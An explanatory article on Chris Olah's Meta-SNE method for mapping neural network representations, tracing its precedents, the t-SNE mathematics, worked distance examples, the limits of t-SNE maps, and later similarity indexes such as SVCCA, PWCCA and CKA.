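# Meta-SNE: Chris Olah's method for mapping neural network representations

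## How neural network representations were compared before 2015

Meta-SNE is a method for drawing a map of neural networks. Each point stands for a representation, meaning what one layer of one network does to a shared set of inputs. Layers that represent mostly the same inputs as similar appear close together. Chris Olah described the method in a blog post, *Visualizing Representations* (2015). Geoffrey Hinton gave it its name, which alludes to t-SNE, a technique he co-invented for mapping data such as images or words.

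Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers had each solved part of the problem of comparing representations before Olah worked on it.

### What a representation is

Olah's example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a computer stores it as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space.

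The network in the example has one hidden layer, a layer between input and output, with 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 784 pixel values by its own 784 weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function. In symbols, the layer turns an image $x$ into

$$h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wx + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

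where $W$ is a table of 100 by 784 weights and $b$ holds the 100 constants. An output layer then reads the 100 numbers in $h$ and names the digit. Training adjusts all the weights until the answers are mostly right.

An image enters the network as 784 numbers and leaves the hidden layer as 100. The hidden layer's representation is the set of these 100-number vectors, one for each image. For the 10,000 test images, it is a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. The raw pixels are the input layer's representation. When Olah plotted both, the digit classes were tangled together in the pixels and much better separated in the hidden layer.

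### Why neurons do not line up

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same training procedure give two different tables. The obvious column-by-column comparison, neuron 1 against neuron 1, fails when the same neurons appear in a different order. For example, a layer with two neurons might receive three images, two of the digit 1 and one of the digit 0. Network A turns them into (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so it gives (0.1, 0.9), (0.1, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). The networks do the same thing, but comparing their first neurons makes them look like opposites.

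Swapping two neurons in a layer doesn't affect the rest of the network if the matching weights in the next layer are swapped too. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orderings. The weights are no easier to compare, for the same reason.

Olah also wanted to ignore rotations and reflections of the whole cloud of points. The next layer only takes weighted sums of the neurons, and for any rotation there is a set of weights that gives the same sums as before. The case is a little weaker than for ignoring the order of the neurons, because it depends on a judgment about what matters, while ignoring the order takes hardly any judgment. Sigmoid neurons tend to output values near 0 or 1, so the points gather at the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Tilting that cube moves some coordinates outside the range a sigmoid neuron can produce.

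Swaps, rotations and reflections are isometries, meaning they preserve the distances between points. In the toy example, the two ones lie 0.1 apart in both networks, and the zero lies about 1.13 from the first of them and 1.06 from the second. Distances are therefore natural to compare, and researchers had been comparing them since at least 1998.

### Comparing networks by their distances

The first of these precedents came from a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had argued that the meaning of a state in a brain or a neural network lies in its position relative to other states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could establish whether two spaces of states were the same, or even similar, since their dimensions might differ in meaning and number. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) responded with a way to measure this similarity.

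They feed the same $m$ inputs to both networks and record the hidden-layer activations. Within each network, they compute the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives a list of $m(m-1)/2$ numbers. They then correlate the two lists. The result does not depend on the order or number of neurons. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a network's activations does not change it, nor does uniformly rescaling them, because correlation ignores scale.

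Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding consisted of 12 light readings as decimals. The "binary" encoding represented the same readings as 96 zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" one spread each reading over five units. The "sequential" encoding used only the sample's serial number, which was still informative because the list was sorted by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden neurons each.

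Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights correlated above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and those involving the sequential encoding were somewhat lower. The real and gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so agreement between their hidden layers shows little. The binary encoding is a better test because its inputs correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two.

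A second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The others agreed closely whatever their size:

| Encoding | Mean correlation between hidden layers of different sizes | Mean correlation between hidden layer and input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real (61 readings) | 0.934 | 0.232 |
| Sequential | 0.934 | 0.333 |

The low figures on the right rule out the explanation that the hidden layers simply copied the inputs. But networks trained on the real encoding correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on the sequential one, lower than in the first experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training. The task itself probably also raised the high scores, because any layer that sorts samples into five tight groups will have short distances within groups and long ones between them. Laakso and Cottrell published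 a fuller journal article in 2000, in which they compared the rank order of the distances.

### The same idea in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the matching problem. They want to test computer models of the brain against recordings, but a model has artificial neurons, while a scanner measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells. They don't know which artificial neuron corresponds to which voxel. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues started from this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), and their method is now known by that name, or RSA.

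RSA avoids the matching by describing each system by how differently it responds to different stimuli. In the procedure described by the Cambridge brain research unit MRC CBU, a researcher takes every pair of stimuli and compares the two response patterns they evoke in a brain region or a model. The results fill a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per stimulus. A common measure of dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between the two patterns, which, unlike Euclidean distance, ignores the overall strength of the responses. Since every table has the same rows and columns, a researcher can compare a brain with a model, or one kind of recording with another, entry by entry. The procedure is the same as Laakso and Cottrell's except for the choice of measure, but it is applied to a much wider range of systems.

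Kriegeskorte and colleagues also drew maps of the tables themselves, in which each point was a brain region or a model. For this they used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places points on a plane so that their distances there match a given table of distances as well as possible. Olah explained one version in an earlier post, *Visualizing MNIST* (2014). If $d^*_{ij}$ is the original distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ their distance on the map, the computer looks for positions that minimise

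$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} \left(d^*_{ij} - d_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

MDS works as if a spring joined every two points, with their original distance as its natural length. The points start at random positions and move until they settle. The springs almost never all reach their natural lengths, because a plane has too little room. MDS also tries to preserve the distance between every pair of points, however far apart, which is a drawback for MNIST. In Olah's example, two similar digits were 4.53 apart and two very different ones were 12.0 apart, less than three times as far.

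### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Hinton designed t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) to preserve near neighbours, even if this distorts long distances. Their 2008 article gives the full algorithm. The journal Computo reissued the article in a new format as *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023).

It begins by turning distances into probabilities. Centre a bell curve on data point $x_i$, then draw another point at random, with chances proportional to the height of the curve at each point. The probability of drawing $x_j$ is

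$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

Close neighbours share nearly all the probability and distant points get next to none. The width of the curve, $\sigma_i$, has to vary from point to point, because some regions of the data are more crowded than others. The user does not set these widths directly. Instead the user picks one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, and the computer searches for the width that gives each point this value:

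$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If the probability is split equally among 30 points, the perplexity is 30, so perplexity is a soft count of neighbours. Typical values are between 5 and 50.

The two directions, from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$, usually give different probabilities. t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of points $n$, so that all pairs together add up to 1:

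$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n} .$$

This also guarantees that an outlier, far from everything, still has some influence on the map.

Next come the positions on the map, $y_1$ to $y_n$, which start out as a tiny random cloud. They get probabilities of their own, from a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}} .$$

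This curve falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. The two curves differ because of crowding. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. The map therefore has too little room for moderately distant points, and they end up packed together in the middle. The slower curve allows a moderate distance in the data to become a large one on the map, which opens gaps between clusters.

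What remains is to make the $q_{ij}$ resemble the $p_{ij}$. t-SNE measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

$C$ rises a lot when near neighbours end up far apart on the map, but only a little when unrelated points end up close together. Gradient descent lowers $C$ by repeatedly moving all the points a small step (1,000 times in the original experiments). Each step pulls a pair of points together if $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and pushes them apart if $q_{ij}$ is larger.

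t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly on 6,000 MNIST images, while Sammon mapping, a close relative of MDS, partly separated only three of them. However, t-SNE can get stuck. In one of Olah's plots, the zeros formed two clusters that never joined, because a group of sixes lay between them. The axes and units of a t-SNE map also have no meaning, so only the closeness of points is informative.

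Nothing in the algorithm requires the $x_i$ to be images. They can be any vectors, including vectors that each describe a whole network.

### A map of networks from their outputs

*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) includes such a map. At the time, deep networks often worked better if each layer learned to capture patterns in unlabelled data before the whole network learned its task. In networks with two hidden layers, this pre-training cut the average error on MNIST from 1.77% to 1.37%. Erhan and colleagues suspected that pre-training steered networks towards solutions they would never reach without it, and they wanted to see where training took the networks.

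Erhan and colleagues could not compare the networks' weights directly, since the same weights can be rearranged in many ways without changing what a network computes. Instead, they ran each network on the whole test set and joined all its outputs into one long vector. With 10,000 images and ten possible digits, each vector has 100,000 numbers. These vectors can be compared without first matching neurons between networks, because each output neuron, such as the one for "3", has the same role in every network. They made such a vector at every stage of training for 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without, and ran t-SNE on all the vectors together.

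The two kinds of network started in different regions of the map and stayed there. Within each kind, the paths ran together for about seven passes through the training data, then split up and never came close again. Erhan and colleagues took this as a sign that each network had reached its own solution, though they said this was hard to guarantee. Because t-SNE does not reliably preserve large distances, they made a second map with Isomap, a method that preserves overall layout. In that map, the pre-trained networks occupied a separate and much smaller region. The second map is the main evidence for any claim about how widely the solutions spread.

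### What was missing at the end of 2014

A map of outputs puts two networks that give the same answers at the same point, even if their hidden layers have nothing in common, and it cannot show where one layer of a network lies relative to another. Laakso and Cottrell's distances describe hidden layers, but they give one number per pair of networks, and a hundred representations make 4,950 pairs, too many to take in from a table. RSA came closest to Meta-SNE, with a table of dissimilarities for each system and a map of the tables, but it was used to study the brain and models of it.

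In these papers, none of the three groups described the hidden layers of many trained networks by their distances and put them all on one map. Olah seems to have reached the idea largely independently. His 2015 post cites none of this work, and he mentions in a footnote only that he had heard similar techniques might be in use in neuroscience. In October 2014, at the end of *Visualizing MNIST*, he had announced that after some work on text he would build techniques "to visualize the space of neural networks".

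## The 2015 method, step by step

Olah did most of the work for *Visualizing Representations* as an intern with Google's deep learning research group, and published the post on 16 January 2015. It begins with pictures of single representations. A layer of two or three neurons can be plotted directly, but wider layers need dimensionality reduction, which uses a technique such as t-SNE or MDS to place high-dimensional points on a plane. Olah applied it to word embeddings (vectors that a network learns for words) and to vectors for Wikipedia articles. He also applied it to a network that translated English into French, and found that its vectors for whole sentences depended mostly on the first word.

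He then plotted the hidden layers of small MNIST networks with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat view that spreads a cloud of points out most. The type of neuron visibly affected the representation. A layer of five sigmoid neurons looked like the shadow of a cube, while a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, looked like spouts shooting out from one point. But every training run produces a new representation, and Olah learned little from a page full of these plots because they were hard to compare, so he wanted one picture of the whole collection.

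### The procedure

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 1,000 MNIST images, and run them through every network in the same order. Record the vectors that each layer of interest assigns to them.
2. For each representation, compute the distance between every pair of inputs. This table is the distance matrix.
3. Flatten the table into one long vector by writing its entries in a row.
4. Run t-SNE on these vectors. Each point on the resulting map is one representation.

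The first two steps match what Laakso and Cottrell did in 1998. They then correlated the lists of distances two at a time, while Olah treats each list as a point in a new high-dimensional space. If $d_X(i,j)$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in representation $X$, the gap between two representations in that space is

$$\Delta(X,Y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i<j} \left(d_X(i,j) - d_Y(i,j)\right)^2} .$$

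t-SNE uses only these gaps. The vectors have the same length however many neurons a layer has, so a layer of five neurons, a layer of a hundred and the raw pixels can all go on the same map.

Ideally the comparison would cover every possible input, but that would require infinitely many distances, so Olah uses a sample. Two representations can agree on the sampled images and differ on others, so a map made from MNIST digits only describes how the networks represent MNIST digits.

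The sample cannot be very large, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. A set of 1,000 inputs yields $1000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ distinct distances, or about 2 megabytes per representation at four bytes a number. All 10,000 MNIST test images would yield almost 50 million distances, or about 200 megabytes. The full table contains each distance twice, plus a diagonal of zeros, but the formula above counts each pair once. Counting pairs twice would multiply every gap by $\sqrt{2}$ without changing the map, because t-SNE adapts its bell curves to the overall scale of the data.

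### Why equal distances mean isometry

Isometries leave all distances the same. Olah states that the reverse also holds: if two representations have the same distances, they are isometric. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, give the argument for a finite set of points. It uses the dot product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A squared distance expands into

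$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = \|x_i\|^2 - 2\, x_i \cdot x_j + \|x_j\|^2 .$$

To go from distances back to points, shift the cloud so that the first input lies at the origin, which changes no distance. The length of $x_i$ is then its distance from the first input, $d_{1i}$, and the equation becomes

$$x_i \cdot x_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{1i}^2 + d_{1j}^2 - d_{ij}^2\right) .$$

The distances therefore determine the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs. The dot products determine the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which together give the shape of the whole cloud. Two clouds with the same distances can thus differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. The argument also works for layers of different widths if we pad the narrower layer's vectors with zeros.

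### An example with three inputs

Suppose a layer of two neurons has a representation $X$ that places three inputs at the corners of a right-angled triangle. The table compares $X$ with a copy turned by 90 degrees, a representation $Z$ that puts all three inputs on a line, and a copy of $X$ at twice the size.

| Representation | Positions of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Distances 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | Gap from $X$ |
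| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X$ | (0,0), (3,0), (0,4) | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| $X$ rotated | (0,0), (0,3), (−4,0) | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| $Z$ | (0,0), (3,0), (1,0) | 3, 1, 2 | 4.24 |
| $X$ doubled | (0,0), (6,0), (0,8) | 6, 8, 10 | 7.07 |

The rotated copy has different coordinates but the same distances, so its gap is 0. The distances of $Z$ differ from those of $X$ by 0, 3 and 3, so its gap is $\sqrt{0 + 9 + 9} = 4.24$. Inputs 1 and 2 are the closest pair in $X$ but the most distant pair in $Z$, so the two representations differ in which inputs are alike.

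The three pairs rank in the same order in the doubled copy as in $X$, yet the doubled copy is further from $X$ than $Z$ is, so the basic method is sensitive to scale. This is a drawback because the next layer of a network can cancel a doubling by halving its weights, just as it can undo a rotation.

Layer width has a similar effect. Sigmoid outputs stay between 0 and 1, so two points in a layer of $n$ sigmoid neurons are at most $\sqrt{n}$ apart. The limit is 2.24 for five neurons and 10 for a hundred. Duplicating every neuron adds no information but multiplies all distances by $\sqrt{2}$. A map that mixes layers of different widths may therefore sort them partly by width.

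One simple remedy is to divide each list of distances by its mean. $X$ and its doubled copy both become (0.75, 1, 1.25), while $Z$ becomes (1.5, 0.5, 1) and lies 0.94 from them. Olah's procedure has no such step, whereas centered kernel alignment, a measure from 2019, is designed to be unaffected by overall scale. Scale is sometimes worth keeping, though, such as when the map is meant to reveal a layer whose outputs shrink towards a single point.

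### The MNIST map and its uses

Olah presents the result as an interactive display with three boxes. The largest, on the left, shows the map of representations. Hovering over a point on the map shows that representation in the middle box, as a plot with one dot per MNIST image. Hovering over a dot in that plot shows the digit in the right box.

Olah requires any picture of high-dimensional data to offer both a high-level view and a way to inspect single points, and the design follows from these requirements. A point's position in a t-SNE plot does not show what the point is. This is a bigger problem on a map of networks than on a map of images, since a reader can recognise a badly written 6 at a glance but not a table of 499,500 distances. The linked boxes also allow a rough check, because two representations that are neighbours on the left should have middle plots that group the digits in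 similar ways. The check is only rough because the middle plot also flattens the data.

The display shows that the procedure runs on real networks and produces a map people can explore. Olah doesn't report measuring how well distances on the map match the distances between representations. He also doesn't test whether networks with the same design or error rate end up close together. The post's text leaves out how many networks are on the map and how he trained them, so a reader couldn't repeat the experiment exactly.

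Olah also proposes uses that he does not demonstrate. He imagines watching a network's representations move across the map during training, among "landmark" representations from past experiments. It would be a good sign if the first layer arrived where a very successful model's first layer was at the same stage. If it drifted towards a group of runs whose learning rate (the size of the steps in training) was too high, the researcher should lower the rate. Erhan and colleagues had already drawn the paths of networks in training, but they used only the networks' outputs and drew the paths after training. Olah's version would include hidden layers and help researchers adjust a run in progress.

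Ordinary t-SNE has no formula for placing a new point on a finished map, and running it again with the new point included may move all the existing points. *openTSNE* (Poličar, Stražar and Zupan, 2024) describes a software library that can add new points while keeping the old ones fixed. It moves each new point until its closeness to the old points on the map matches its closeness to them in the data. With this method, a researcher could add a training run to a map of past runs one snapshot at a time.

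Olah also suggests using the map to see whether two models with similar results work alike internally, which a map of outputs cannot show. He gives no example of two such models.

### Variations

In the footnotes, Olah sketches several changes to the basic method, one of which is to compare analogies. Differences between word embeddings are known to carry meaning. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". For four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, one could record the distance between $x_a - x_b$ and $x_c - x_d$, and compare representations by these distances. Olah notes that the ordinary distances between pairs of inputs already contain this information in principle, which follows from the isometry argument, so the change only gives it more weight. It would also take more computation, since there are far more sets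 of four inputs than pairs.

He also suggests applying a non-linear function to every distance, to sharpen the contrast between close and distant inputs. He doesn't name a function, but $e^{-d}$ is one possibility. It turns short distances into sizeable numbers and long ones into numbers near zero. In the three-input example, it puts the doubled copy 0.05 from $X$ and $Z$ 0.37 away, which reverses their order. Scale still matters, but a disagreement about close neighbours now matters much more.

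John MacCuish had proposed the Mantel test as a way to compare distance matrices in a comment on an earlier post of Olah's. The test correlates the entries of two matrices, then shuffles the order of the inputs in one of them many times to see how often a correlation that high arises by chance. The correlation ignores scale, so $X$ has a correlation of 1 with its doubled copy. Its correlation with $Z$ is −0.5. The test gives a number for each pair of representations but, unlike meta-SNE, doesn't produce a map.

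Olah points out that other kinds of dimensionality reduction could replace t-SNE in the last step. The choice of technique considerably affects what a reader can learn from the map.

### Reading distances on the map

Olah suggests thinking of the distance between two representations on the map as how much they differ in which inputs they represent as similar. He also warns that only closeness means much in a t-SNE plot. The two statements are consistent for neighbouring points but conflict for distant ones, and later work on t-SNE supports the warning.

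Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the algorithm on artificial data whose true layout they knew. In one trial they made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At low perplexity, meaning few neighbours per point, the clusters looked equally far apart. Perplexity 50 showed the spacing well, but when they increased the clusters to 200 points each, none of the values they tried worked. Cluster size was also unreliable, as two clusters came out about equally large although one was ten times as spread out as the other. A tight group of networks on a meta-SNE map is therefore weak evidence that their representations are very similar.

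Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, found a mathematical reason for some of this. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. The bell curve turns the constant into a factor in both the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$, so it cancels. Suppose the squared distance between two networks is 1 if they are in the same group and 100 if they are in different groups. Networks in different groups are then ten times as far apart as networks in the same group. Adding 1,000 changes the squared distances to 1,001 and 1,100. Networks in different groups are now only about 5% further apart than networks in the same group, yet the map shows the same two clusters.

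This could easily happen with real networks. Each training run's distances include some random variation of their own. Across hundreds of thousands of distances, that variation adds roughly the same amount to every squared gap. The map then shows what the groups have in common but hides how much individual runs differ. This may help someone looking for the effect of a design choice, and Bergam and colleagues accept that it may help filter out noise, but it would mislead someone asking whether two models work alike inside.

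Outliers are a particular problem for the training use. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and all the other points by the width of the rest of the data. They proved that in a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset, this value can't be much above 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice it seldom passed 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

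This happens because every point must share out a fixed amount of probability among the others, so even a very strange point gets "neighbours". The same holds for a new point on a fixed map. A training run that drifts towards a known group of bad runs should be visible on the map, since that depends on closeness, but a run that fails in a new way may land among the landmarks and look normal.

Running t-SNE several times offers only limited protection. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a knotted loop of points came out in different shapes on repeated runs at perplexity 2 and in the same shape every time at perplexity 50. But *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes datasets on which the layout is very stable because it fits the noise. One of its remedies is to disturb the data slightly before each run. In meta-SNE, this is easy to do by drawing a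 new sample of images and recomputing the distance matrices.

Olah never tied the method to t-SNE, which is a good answer to much of this. MDS tries to reproduce the distances themselves, so distance on an MDS map can reasonably be read as disagreement, as far as the fit allows. *Quantifying and maximizing the information flux in recurrent neural networks* (2023) used MDS to map networks' weight matrices, on the grounds that t-SNE often scrambles global structure.

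MDS can fail too. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found that it produced a blur from 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, which were all at similar distances from one another. But on 23,800 mouse brain cells, it clearly showed three major classes of cell that t-SNE had split into about a dozen separate families. The first two principal components captured 49% of the variance in the cell data and under 7% in the Wikipedia data. This percentage is easy to compute for a set of flattened distance matrices, and would give some idea of whether a two-dimensional map can preserve the distances between them.

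Users can also improve t-SNE itself by starting from a PCA layout instead of random positions, as Poličar and colleagues recommend. This tends to put related clusters in the same part of the map. They also note that a higher perplexity improves the overall layout but loses some fine detail. Perplexity has to stay below the number of points, though, and here each point is a network, so there may be only a few dozen.

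A researcher who sees two groups far apart on the map can compute the distances between them directly from the flattened vectors, which exist before t-SNE runs. De Bodt and colleagues advise this kind of independent test for any pattern that someone first notices in a two-dimensional plot.

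## From maps to similarity scores, 2015 to 2019

Olah's post left open whether networks that perform equally well also represent data in the same way. Several research groups worked on this question over the next four years, mostly using similarity indexes instead of maps. A similarity index is a single number that measures how alike two representations are.

### Matching neurons one by one

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all had validation accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%.

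The first five layers of these networks are convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies one small filter at every position in the image. Li and colleagues recorded every neuron's output on the whole validation set. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose output correlated with it most strongly. Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, but many others had none:

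| Convolutional layer | Neurons in the layer | Share with no match above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

These figures come from a single pair of networks and would change with a different cut-off. The choice of correlation probably affects them less. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

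Two networks can represent images in the same way even if a neuron in one has no partner in the other. For example, rotating a layer of four uncorrelated neurons with equal variance can make each new neuron half the sum of the old ones, with a suitable pattern of minus signs. Each new neuron then has a correlation of only 0.5 or −0.5 with each old one. But the rotation preserves all distances between inputs, so meta-SNE would treat the two layers as identical.

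To examine this possibility, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each target almost as well as all 256 did. In the first layer, the average was 4.7, with some loss of accuracy. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks represent the same information but divide it up differently. For example, one network might use six neurons for faces where another uses five.

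The predictions were poor in layers 3 to 5 even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. Matching had also failed most often in these layers, so it remained unclear whether the networks really differed there. Matching single neurons has not become much more successful since. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a 2024 comparison of five independently trained GPT-2 language models found that only 1–5% of neurons met its threshold for being universal.

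### SVCCA: comparing whole layers

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gave up matching single neurons. They describe a neuron by the list of its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so 50 images give a list of 50 numbers. A layer is then the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' lists. Their method compares two layers in two steps:

1. Apply singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, to each layer. Keep only the strongest directions, enough to explain 99% of the variance.
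2. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to what remains. CCA finds a weighted sum of the directions in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

If $X$ and $Y$ are the two tables of activations after step 1, with one row per input, the first correlation is

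$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Yv).$$

The SVCCA score is the average of all the correlations $\rho_i$. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists the average of their squares as another standard choice.

Step 1 is there because CCA alone cannot separate signal from noise. Suppose a layer has 50 useful directions, and two larger layers each have the same 50 plus 150 more. The extra directions are noise in one of the larger layers and carry useful information in the other. CCA gives the same result when it compares the first layer with either of them.

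Meta-SNE ignores only isometries, while the CCA step in SVCCA ignores any invertible linear change to a representation, such as stretching it in one direction or shearing it. The argument for ignoring these changes is that a change in the next layer's weights can undo them.

Raghu and colleagues tested SVCCA mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. In a layer of 512 neurons, the 25 most important directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. They also compared each layer at several points in training with its final state, and found that the layers nearest the input generally settled first. This led them to Freeze Training, which stops updating these layers early. It saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

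This is a practical example of watching representations change during training, as Olah had imagined. But the comparison needs the finished network, so its results can only guide later runs.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) illustrates the method with two networks whose most active neurons had no clear correspondence. After alignment, the top two pairs of directions were almost identical, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because CCA finds the directions that agree best and lists them first.

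### Equal performance, different representations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many of the correlations kept changing long after a network's accuracy had levelled off. They took the directions involved to be noise, which a plain average counts as heavily as everything else. Their version, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the average with

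$$\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, z_j \rangle\right|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th direction that CCA finds in the first layer and $z_j$ is the list of outputs of that layer's neuron $j$. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and directions that account for more of the layer's output get more weight.

They used PWCCA to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Both groups learned their training data almost perfectly. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks differed from each other about as much as either did from a network trained on correct labels, even though they had memorised the same shuffled labels.

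Their largest experiment comes closest to Olah's question. They trained 200 networks of the same design at various learning rates and measured the PWCCA distance between the eighth layers of every pair. The networks fell into five groups, which Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) describes as similar in performance but highly dissimilar in their representations. An earlier study had sorted the networks by their robustness to the removal of neurons and found almost exactly the same groups. This agreement makes it unlikely that the groups were just an artifact of PWCCA.

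There is also a theoretical reason not to infer similar representations from equal performance. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses linear networks, which only take weighted sums. Two such networks can perform the same task while differing widely in which inputs they represent as similar. These similarities are certain to match if both networks use the smallest weights that can do the task, which happens when training starts from small random weights.

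Other measurements suggested that even networks trained in the same way had little in common. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for pairs of neuron groups, one from each network, in which every neuron could be closely approximated by a weighted sum of the neurons in the other group. They found very little overlap in almost all convolutional layers. But *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) used a simple example to argue that such low scores are expected, which would make them poor evidence of a real difference.

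### Why CCA ignores too much

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity index unaffected by invertible linear changes is uninformative in wide layers. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible linear change can then move the inputs into any other arrangement that meets the same condition, so the index gives all these arrangements the same score against any third representation. This can happen in practice, since some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are images in the training set.

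The earlier three-input example shows the problem. $X$ places the inputs at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4), and $Z$ places them on a line at 0, 3 and 1, so the two representations have different pairs of inputs closest together. SVCCA still gives them a perfect score of 1, because the position in $Z$ is exactly the first neuron of $X$ plus a quarter of the second. Any other three positions on the line would also score 1, unless all three were the same, because $X$ has enough neurons to reproduce any three numbers up to an added constant.

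Kornblith and colleagues' second objection was that a stretch affects how the network learns, even though the next layer can cancel it. Rotating a layer's activations, by contrast, leaves the likely course of training unchanged if the starting weights have no preferred direction. This supports Olah's decision to ignore rotations, which he had made on intuition. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that distances between inputs are similar across networks with different starting weights, as one would hope when using distances to compare networks.

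### From distances to CKA

Their own index, centered kernel alignment (CKA), adapts a measure from earlier work on kernels, which are functions that score the similarity of two inputs. In its linear form it compares Gram matrices, the tables of dot products between inputs. Shift each representation so that every neuron's average output is zero. The Gram matrices are then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Linear CKA multiplies their matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the size of both tables:

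$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If we flatten each table into a vector, as in meta-SNE, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

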